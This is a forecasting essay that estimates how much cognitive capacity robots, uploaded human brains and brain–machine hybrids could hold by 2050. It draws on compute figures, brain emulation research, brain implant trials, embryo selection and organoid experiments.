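Suppose that a billion robots exist in 2050 and each carries 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. Together they have 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is half of a low estimate for data centres in 2050 (2 × 10²⁴) and a twentieth of a higher one (2 × 10²⁵). The low estimate is a hundred times the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and requires growth of 20% a year. The higher one requires 32%. Both rates are far below the recent rate, so both estimates favour the robots.

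Chips that fast would drain a robot's battery today, since a data centre uses about 1,500 watts for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If computing per watt improved by 12% a year, half the rate implied by Dean's figures, each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 90 watts by 2050.

The next table shows the percentage of all machine computing power that is physically inside robots, for different numbers of robots and different shares of their computing done in data centres. Each robot uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total.

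| Robots | Low estimate, all on board | Low estimate, 90% off board | High estimate, all on board | High estimate, 90% off board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 33% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 billion | 83% | Impossible | 33% | 4.8% |

One combination is impossible because the robots would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s from data centres that have only 2 × 10²⁴. Robots hold most of the capacity in only one case, where there are ten billion of them, data centres grow slowly and the robots do all their thinking on board.

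Counting raw operations probably overstates robots' share of cognitive work. A robot uses much of its computing for balance and grasping, and its body limits how fast it can finish a job. With ten times the computing, it still couldn't fold ten shirts at once, whereas a data centre could use the same chips to work on ten problems in parallel.

### Classifying a robot run from a data centre

The classification rule classifies a robot's mind by how it gained its abilities, regardless of where its chips are. This rule can matter more than any number in the table.

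In one scenario, data centres match the low estimate, 1.5 billion robots do 90% of their thinking off board, and foundation-model systems use the rest of the data centres. Only 7% of machine computing power is then inside the robots. If the robots' models gained most of their abilities from the web, embodied minds hold none of the total computing power and foundation-model systems hold all of it. If the models gained most of their abilities through robot bodies, embodied minds hold 70%. The robots, chips and software could look the same in both cases to anyone watching them work.

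In that example, human brains would still perform about four times as many operations as all the machines combined, so the classification affects only which machine form ranks highest. With the higher estimate for data centres, the classification could determine which kind of mind has the most capacity overall, but embodied minds would need more than ten billion robots to rank first, even under the classification that favours them.

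Today's robot models are hard to classify as embodied or not. About four-fifths of π0.7's weights started out in a model trained on web images and text, but its skill at folding and pouring comes largely from robot data. Teleoperation makes classification harder, because a person makes the decisions and a robot carries them out. Future models would fit the embodied category better if they learned more from robots' own attempts, and less well if they learned more from videos of people.

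A forecaster could settle borderline cases by experiment. Engineers would train one version of the model without robot experience and another without web data, then see which loses more ability on the fixed set of tasks used to measure cognitive work. Because those tasks include much writing, analysis and planning, robot experience will probably account for a minority of the abilities of a single model that designs bridges and folds laundry in 2050. The rule would then count all of that model's capacity, including what it uses to move the robot's arms, as belonging to foundation-model systems.

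## Assessing uploaded human brains

Nobody has yet made a faithful upload of a worm. Uploaded human brains would hold a large share of cognitive capacity in 2050 only if somebody learned to make a faithful one well before then and the world's chips ran more than a billion of them.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the engineering needed for whole brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap, when the field was mostly theory. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest update. It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which has to give them for the same internal reasons. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent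 one. An emulation would either recall the memory or say that it had none.

Making an upload takes six steps:

1. Preserve the brain so that its fine structure survives.
2. Slice it or expand it, and image all of it.
3. Trace every neuron and connection through the images.
4. Find the rules by which the neurons respond to signals and change with experience.
5. Run the model.
6. Check it against the original.

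### Preserving a brain and its memories

Every method that can image a whole brain's synapses destroys the brain, so the person has to die first. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method that preserves structure best, fixes the tissue chemically and then cools it. This keeps the wiring and probably most of the molecules in place, but stops all activity.

Long-term memories can survive a pause in brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes with memories and personality largely intact. *Structural brain preservation* adds avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped in the cold. Worms have also kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors ran that experiment, notes that nobody has independently replicated it. In all these cases the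 living tissue restarted by itself, whereas an engineer working from a chemically fixed brain would have to read the memories out of its structure.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether long-term memories could be decoded from a preserved brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may hold the median view. The median chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded that animal's brain cells while it was alive.

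Only 7% to 12% of the invited scientists responded. The invitation mentioned only memory, so enthusiasm for uploading probably didn't determine who took part. The questions also assumed ideal preservation, whereas in most real deaths the brain starts to decay before anyone can preserve it.

### Imaging and tracing 86 billion neurons

An electron microscope can resolve individual synapses, but only in slices tens of nanometres thick, and it shows little of the tissue's chemistry. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that expands it up to twentyfold, which makes the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. Technicians can also stain particular proteins, which helps to show what each synapse does.

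A human brain has 86 billion neurons in 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, according to the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A full scan with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres wide would contain 1–1.5 × 10²¹ voxels. The report estimates that this would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data (2–2.8 × 10²¹ bytes). The web summary gives half that, probably because its figure uses one byte per voxel and the report's uses two.

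*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,200 to 3,600 times the volume, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 220,000 to 360,000 microscope-years.

Expansion microscopy could be much faster. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) lists a microscope for expanded tissue that images about 10¹³ voxels in an hour for $125. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take 11,000 to 17,000 microscope-years and cost $13 billion to $19 billion. But the list is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and an earlier entry for the same type of microscope is ten times slower. The systems that have imaged whole mouse brains at high speed had lower resolution than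 electron microscopes, and nobody has yet combined the speed with the detail that tracing requires.

Software then traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the tracing of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. If human neurons also took 40 hours each, correcting all 86 billion in a brain would take 3.4 trillion hours. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts the human work about 80-fold, which would still leave 43 billion hours, or a year's work for 21 million people. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

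Schons expects software to do nearly all of the proofreading within years. That seems reasonable, since AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers. Even so, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent small animals, but it would have to fall to one cent to map a human brain for about $1 billion. The largest human sample imaged in this detail is one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

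### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

A lack of data, rather than of computing power, has held back efforts to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped its 300 or so neurons by 1986, and Schons points out that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't show how strongly or how quickly one affects another. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. The original diagram combined parts of several animals, and as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Many diagrams miss some of the gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells.

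Some of the worm's signals bypass its wiring. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that weren't expected from the wiring diagram.

Recording the neurons' activity could fill some of these gaps, but this is hard to do because the worm's head swings about while it crawls. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes.

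The models reflect these limits. The model from OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, links 136 model neurons to a simulated body and steers it in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its developers checked five representative neurons against direct electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from those five. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Neither model can learn, and no worm model includes neuropeptides.

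Nobody has managed to emulate a worm's 300 neurons after four decades, and critics often argue that this makes emulating a human brain's 86 billion hopeless. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it wriggles, in some ways harder than larger animals. The failure also reflects a lack of effort, since fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. But his reply does little to support human emulation, because recording every neuron in a living human brain is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Engineers would have to infer what most of the neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do for the worm.

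Kording and colleagues propose to solve this with machine learning. Researchers would image pieces of tissue in molecular detail, measure how the same pieces respond to stimulation, and train a model to predict the responses from the images. They could then apply the model to brains that nobody had recorded. Kording and colleagues compare the idea to AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein shapes from a large standard collection of examples. No such collection exists for synapses. They also warn that the plan might fail because a still image may not reveal a synapse's chemical state, small errors might compound across a whole brain, or the mammalian cortex may vary too much.

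### Brains that can't learn

Schons lists the parts that any brain emulation needs, including changes in wiring, and says that no existing model has them all. Most models have fixed connections. An upload with fixed connections could react to things and might follow a conversation for a few minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory of it.

Language models also do useful work with frozen weights, but developers train them to work from text that they can reread. A brain changes its connections to keep track of almost anything that lasts longer than a few minutes, so a frozen upload might do short tasks but not a job that would take a person a week. It would also be an incomplete copy of a person, since people learn.

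The rules of learning are harder to discover than the rules by which neurons respond. A response takes milliseconds, and researchers can measure it repeatedly in the same cell. Lasting changes take hours or days and depend on hormones, recent activity and the state of many proteins. The methods that show those proteins in detail kill the tissue, so researchers can observe each sample at only one moment.

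Mistakes in an upload's learning rules could be hard to notice. Sedatives and lack of sleep impair memory formation in people whose neural wiring is intact. Similarly, an upload with slightly wrong rules might seem normal for an hour but gradually become a different person over a year.

### Flies, fish and mice

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal with a complete connectome, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of its whole brain. When they simulated sugar signals in the taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, and the model also predicted the circuits for grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

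In 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon published the code for its brain model, which came from the Berkeley work, but not the new part that linked the model to the body. Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley study and is one of the report's five authors, holds shares in Eon.

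A newly released connectome of the male fly's central nervous system prompted many more demonstrations, including one of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Of the demonstrations whose code he could find, most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and couldn't play others.

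*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the connectome as the architecture of a controller trained to move a simulated fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from a model without such training. The difference matters because, according to Kording and colleagues, a model whose missing values come from training on one task may need retraining for another. Success at the task is therefore weak evidence that the values match the animal's. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), the model's reflexes still worked when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins. Computing power is no obstacle at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip.

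The best dataset combining a brain's wiring and activity may soon come from a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it behaved, then scanned the same brain, and expected to finish its connectome in 2026. They have published a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the recorded activity. Predicting activity that modellers haven't seen would be a much better test of an emulation than a video of a walking fly, because they can't adjust their models to fit it.

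Researchers have mapped the wiring of only parts of the mouse brain. The largest wiring diagram covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain, and a US government project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Simulations can be much larger than the maps. Kording and colleagues cite a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons, but its makers had no complete wiring diagram to copy.

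### How many uploads the chips could run

Computers can already run a crude model the size of a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation covered five minutes of brain activity. Communication delays between chips were the main reason it ran at 1/120 of real speed, which would give an upload 12 minutes of thought per day.

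Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain model running in real time needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). Most of the computation is used to simulate synapses. Updating 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses 10,000 times a second, at eight operations per update, takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Better software could avoid most of this computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If each synapse received one signal a second and each signal took 100 operations, the synapses would need only 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons would then need more computation than the synapses. The brain's 86 billion neurons would need 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 4 million FLOP/s each, the top of the report's range for mouse neurons. Learning and communication would add to the total, so 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is a reasonable range for an efficient upload. The top of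 that range equals Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for modelling the neurons' firing. Nobody has demonstrated these savings on a machine of the necessary size.

The higher estimate for data centres in 2050 was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 20 billion H100-equivalents. The table shows how many uploads these chips could run if they ran nothing else. It assumes 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, as on the original H100. The last row uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allows just one byte per synapse.

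| FLOP/s per upload | Uploads, if computing is the limit | Memory per upload | Uploads, if memory is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2 million | 1–3 petabytes | 0.5–1.6 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 20 million | 1–3 petabytes | 0.5–1.6 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 67 million | 1–3 petabytes | 0.5–1.6 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 billion | 0.2 petabytes | 8 million |

If computing were the only limit, 20 to 67 million uploads running on all the world's AI chips and working around the clock could supply 0.5 to 1.6 billion human-hours a day. Nine billion people working an average of four hours a day would supply 36 billion, so the uploads would do at most about 4% as much work as the humans. They would do less if they got tired and slept as their originals did.

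If each upload ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 20 billion uploads could supply 480 billion human-hours a day, 13 times as many as the human population would. But each would have only 80 gigabytes of memory, which is less than one byte per neuron and far too little to record the neuron's synapses.

Once memory is included, uploads do at most about 0.5% as much work as humans in any row of the table. Schons's figures also suggest that uploads would do little work compared with humans. He estimates that a model of a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would occupy 20,000 graphics chips. At that rate, 20 billion chips would run a million uploads, and today's 39 million H100-equivalents would run about 2,000.

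Matching nine billion people would take 1.5 billion uploads. At one petabyte each, they would need more than 900 times the memory in the table's entire stock of chips, although manufacturers could build machines with far more memory per unit of computing.

Engineers could also compress an upload by training a smaller network to copy what it does, much as they train small language models to copy large ones. No one knows how far they could compress it without losing the person. A network that copied only the outputs would be a simulation, like the one trained on the diary, and wouldn't pass the test for an upload. Ordinary chips might also be the wrong hardware. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, reports that some researchers who reject the computational view of the brain think an emulation might need brain-like chips. If it does, the world's AI chips couldn't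 run any uploads.

### When the first human upload might arrive

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median years for each level of confidence.

| Brain | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

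Based on these answers, the chance of a human emulation by 2050 is well under 10%. The respondents answered in 2024, before PATHFINDER came out, and most neuroscientists don't work on emulation.

Some forecasters are more hopeful about brain emulation. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. His optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse, at about $1 billion, and the late 2040s for a human, at tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His human budget depends on scanning becoming much cheaper, since he estimates that a human connectome alone would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, also puts human emulation a few decades away, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report, so this isn't independent support. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026)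 puts a connectome-based model of a primate brain ten years away. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which isn't credible because most of the mouse brain is still unmapped.

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data without any one person's memories. Such an emulation may not count as an upload, which must be a copy of a particular scanned brain. It would arguably qualify if its wiring came from one person and its response rules from many, but it would not if the wiring were also an average.

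Most people who have compared the two expect AGI to come before emulation. AI developers already have systems that do skilled work, while the fourth step of emulation still requires solving open scientific problems. Partial knowledge of the brain is also likely to improve AI long before it yields a faithful copy, as Bostrom argued. AGI would help with emulation far more than the reverse, since it could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulation software.

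Even with AGI, the laboratory work would take time. Schons doubts that AI would speed up emulation as much as people expect, because the work involves dozens of interdependent physical steps, and chemistry limits how fast many of them can go. In an illustrative schedule, two rounds of experiments on how neurons learn might take six months, since neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Testing the whole procedure on mice might take another six months. Scanning a human brain would then take a year with 14,000 fast microscopes, or three months with 56,000. The total is 15 months to two years if nothing goes wrong and factories build the microscopes in the meantime. Failed scans, or a decision to test on monkeys first, could easily extend it to five or ten years.

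If AGI arrived in the 2030s, a human upload by 2050 would therefore be possible. Uploads would still be less likely to hold much capacity because they would arrive after other AI systems were already doing the work, and each upload would need thousands of chips that those systems could use.

More money could bring the dates forward. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt to upload a fly or fish brain. The $100 billion for a human connectome is about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. Funding on that scale could buy the microscopes and the paired measurements that Kording and colleagues want, but it would do less to shorten the testing. Checking whether an upload learns and remembers like a person over a year takes a year, unless the model runs faster than real time. The largest model so far ran 120 times slower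 than real time.

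## Assessing hybrids of brain and machine

Hybrids avoid the hardest problem of uploading, because a living brain keeps doing the work that nobody knows how to copy. The three routes to a hybrid are connecting a brain to a computer, changing the genes that build a brain, and growing neurons on a chip. Each route has its own limits, so a forecaster should estimate each one separately.

### How an implant reads a brain

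An implanted brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, used for almost two years. It works in four steps:

1. Surgeons put four arrays of 64 electrodes into the part of his cortex that controls speech movements. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons.
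2. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts this activity into probabilities for each English speech sound, every 80 milliseconds.
3. A language model finds the most likely words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
4. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct them, and a computer can read them out in a copy of his former voice.

Another decoder moves a cursor when he imagines moving his hand. Both decoders work from the brain's commands for movement. They recover what he is trying to say or do, but little of the thinking behind it.

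He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the best decoder got over 99% of words right. In everyday use he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct.

Very few people have brain–computer implants, although trials began in 1998, according to Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal, in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*. A systematic review by Jovanovic, Yusuf and colleagues found 80 different participants in 112 studies. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in January 2026. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that by November it had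 more than 30, and American regulators had approved its first "pivotal" trial, a more advanced stage of testing. Its rival Paradromics gave its first trial participant an implant in June and plans to enrol ten, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*.

China approved an implant called NEO for sale in March 2026, after trials with 4 and then 32 people. Its electrodes sit inside the skull but outside the brain tissue. Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, believe this was the first approval of such a device anywhere. They also counted 134 registered Chinese trials of brain-computer interfaces, of which 106 used sensors outside the body and only four put electrodes into the brain.

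The review's 80 participants, Neuralink's 30 and NEO's 36 add up to about 150 people, though some may be counted twice and others missed. Neuralink's total grew by more than 40% in ten months. If the world's total grew at that rate, it would double about every 19 months and reach four to five million by the end of 2050. If each of those people did four hours of skilled work a day, together they would supply about 18 million human-hours a day, or 0.05% of the 36 billion assumed for the whole population. To reach a billion people, the total would have to double every 13 months for 24 years.

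Growth on that scale would need healthy people to want brain surgery, but today's trials aim to help people with impairments. Neuralink's first study recruits people with paralysed limbs, and China's official definition covers only devices that help with impaired functions. Evidence on safety is also limited. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Neuralink says it has seen no serious harm from its device. But some of the electrode threads in its first patient's brain pulled back, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company changed its procedure as a result.

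### Ten bits a second

Musk has argued that people need implants because speaking and typing are too slow for communicating with computers. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) reply in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain itself is the slow part. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, which means the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

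Hand speed doesn't seem to be the bottleneck in human performance. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so one record holder who took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds did so at 11.8 bits a second. He spent only slightly longer on the moves, but would have spent much longer on them if his hands had been the limit.

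The typing formula puts implants on the same scale. The table assumes five characters a word and one bit a character.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted finger movements (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
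| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended pace for narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The first row gives the top speed of one of the two participants in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's numbers are the company's own claims. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports its further claims that several users control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, as fast as able-bodied people control a mouse, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. The man in the ALS study controlled his cursor at 2.9 bits a second, though on a different test. Speech implants had already reached 62 words a minute in 2023, so recent progress has been more in accuracy and independent use than in speed.

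Researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists rates from about 5 bits a second for simple reactions and memorising digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure contested and puts the stage of the brain's processing that handles one thing at a time at tens of bits a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. A 100-megabit home internet connection is two million times faster than even 50 bits a second.

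Paradromics reports more than 200 bits a second in benchmark tests of its implant. That measures how much information the device can transmit, and a user would still have to produce 200 bits' worth of choices each second to use all of that capacity. The company's chief executive, Matt Angle, largely accepts that human thought is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number is only a few characters. More electrodes can similarly make decoding more accurate without the user thinking any faster. He also argues that high-rate links matter for restoring experiences such as sight, which a spoken description can't replace.

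### Would a faster link add thinking?

A faster link between brain and machine would mostly add input and output. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals an interface can record, the brain states a decoder can identify, and the information a person can confirm and use. Recording more signals doesn't proportionally increase the information a person can confirm and use. A decoder may detect a word that the user is only considering or has decided not to say, so the user still has to choose what to say. Jiang acknowledges that people may form plans faster than their behaviour reveals, since existing measurements all rely on natural channels such as hands and voices.

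Saving time on input and output would still help. Suppose a worker spends five hours a day on skilled work, but one of those hours goes to waiting for her own typing and reading. An implant that removed all of that waiting would give her five productive hours instead of four, making her 1.25 times as productive. The gain is much larger for someone who can't speak or move, but it restores their capacity to work rather than raising it above the usual human level.

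Kurzweil's case for merger is stronger because it doesn't depend on faster typing. In his later writing, he expects people to connect their neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to an artificial extension in the cloud, and so think with more cortex, much as our ancestors did when theirs grew. The limit of 10 bits a second applies to behaviour, and the brain carries far more information internally. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits a second. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres join the brain's two halves, which work together without putting thoughts into words. An artificial region with similar connections could help to form a thought before the limit on behaviour applied. People would also have a strong motive to connect, since machines might otherwise overtake them.

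Nobody has come close to building such a link. The Paradromics implant has a little over 400 electrodes. To reach 200 million connections by 2050, engineers would have to double the number of connections every 15 months, and each one would have to send signals into the brain as well as read them. The brain would then have to learn to use the new region. Jiang doubts that an implant could simply install physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and practice. He leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

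Even a link that good might add little to the hybrids' share of cognitive capacity, because an extension that works nearly as well without the person counts as a machine.

### Genetic enhancement would take a generation

A child conceived in 2030 will be about 20 at the end of 2050. Almost everyone who will be an adult by then has already been born, so genetic enhancement can affect the forecast only through births in the next few years.

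The available method is embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA, adds up thousands of small genetic effects into a score, and implants the embryo that scores highest. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

gain in IQ points = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts, and k depends on the number of embryos. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves R² because siblings' scores vary only half as much as strangers' scores do.

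Estimates of the gain differ mainly because they assume different values of R². *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect, an American start-up, was telling customers to expect more than six points, which would require an R² of nearly 15% with ten embryos. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos, which would require an R² of 50%.

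Critics of the higher estimates point out that a score can predict differences between families better than differences between siblings, partly because parents' genes also affect the home their children grow up in. Most scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. Nobody can check a company's promise until the children are old enough to take reliable tests.

Embryo selection would add very little capacity by 2050 even if the companies were right. Suppose parents selected a million embryos a year from 2027 to 2030, each child gained six IQ points, and each point added 1% to the skilled work a person can do. Those four million young adults would add about a million human-hours a day in 2050, or 0.003% of the human total. Even if all of the world's roughly 130 million births a year in that period came from embryo selection, with a gain of 12 points worth 2% each, they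 would add only 1.4%.

People born from selected embryos would count as unenhanced humans under the classification rule, because they have no engineered genes. Gene editing could produce hybrids, but an editor would have to change a great many genetic variants safely, because thousands affect intelligence and most do so very slightly. Someone who gained only a few IQ points from editing would still count as an unenhanced human, since they would lose little ability without it.

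### Neurons grown on chips

Living neurons on a chip are a clearer case of a hybrid. In the best-known experiment, Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew about 800,000 human or mouse cells on an array of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Their rallies became longer within five minutes, though they still played poorly by human standards. Other neuroscientists objected to the paper's title, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, because they thought "sentience" was far too strong a word.

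Those cells lay in a flat layer, but Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, used an organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. They converted recordings of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, played these to the organoid, and trained ordinary software to identify the speaker from the tissue's response. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78%. Conventional programs do this task easily, and one of them made the final identification in this experiment.

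A human brain has about 107,000 times as many neurons as the Pong culture. Cortical Labs, the company behind that experiment, launched a commercial version in 2025 at about $35,000. At that price, a brain's worth of neurons would cost almost $4 billion, and they would sit in separate dishes with none of a brain's long-range wiring. The organoids are hard to enlarge because they lack blood vessels, so cells near the centre run out of oxygen.

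Supporters hope to exploit the low energy use of living neurons, since a whole brain runs on 20 watts. But that saving matters only if the neurons can do useful work, and so far they have done nothing that would save a skilled person an hour, so their contribution in human-hours is zero. To change that by 2050, researchers would have to learn how to grow large, organised tissue, keep it alive for years and teach it a job. Foundation-model systems can already do many jobs, and developers can copy them in minutes.

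### Dividing one person's capacity between brain and machine

Hybrids could most plausibly hold a large share of cognitive capacity in 2050 if forecasters credit them with work done in data centres. In an example with invented numbers, an implant connects an engineer to a foundation model. She can do 4 hours of skilled work a day without the model, the model can do 96 human-hours a day without her, and together they can do 110.

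Under a whole-system rule, the forecaster credits the hybrid with everything the linked pair can do. Under a removal rule, the forecaster disconnects each part in turn, credits it with what it can still do alone, and gives the hybrid only the remainder.

| Rule | Unenhanced human | Foundation-model system | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Removal | 4 | 96 | 10 |

With 400 million such people, the whole-system rule gives hybrids 44 billion human-hours a day, more than the 34 billion that everyone else in a population of 9 billion supplies. The removal rule gives hybrids only 4 billion. It fits the general classification better, because most of the pair's work would continue if the person disconnected.

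The result changes if the model depends on her to know which designs are worth pursuing. Suppose it could do only 20 useful hours alone. The pair still manages 110, so the removal rule now gives the hybrid 86 hours, or 78% of the total. But the pair might manage 108 hours with a keyboard instead of the implant. The implant would then account for only 2 hours, and the rest would be ordinary teamwork between a human and a machine.

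The man in the ALS study is easier to classify. A language model helps predict his words, but he decides what to say. Like a hearing implant, his device does little of the thinking, so his capacity counts as human.

### What people add to human-AI teams

Experiments on human-AI teams can show how much combining the two helps, although the participants used screens and keyboards. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. They also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

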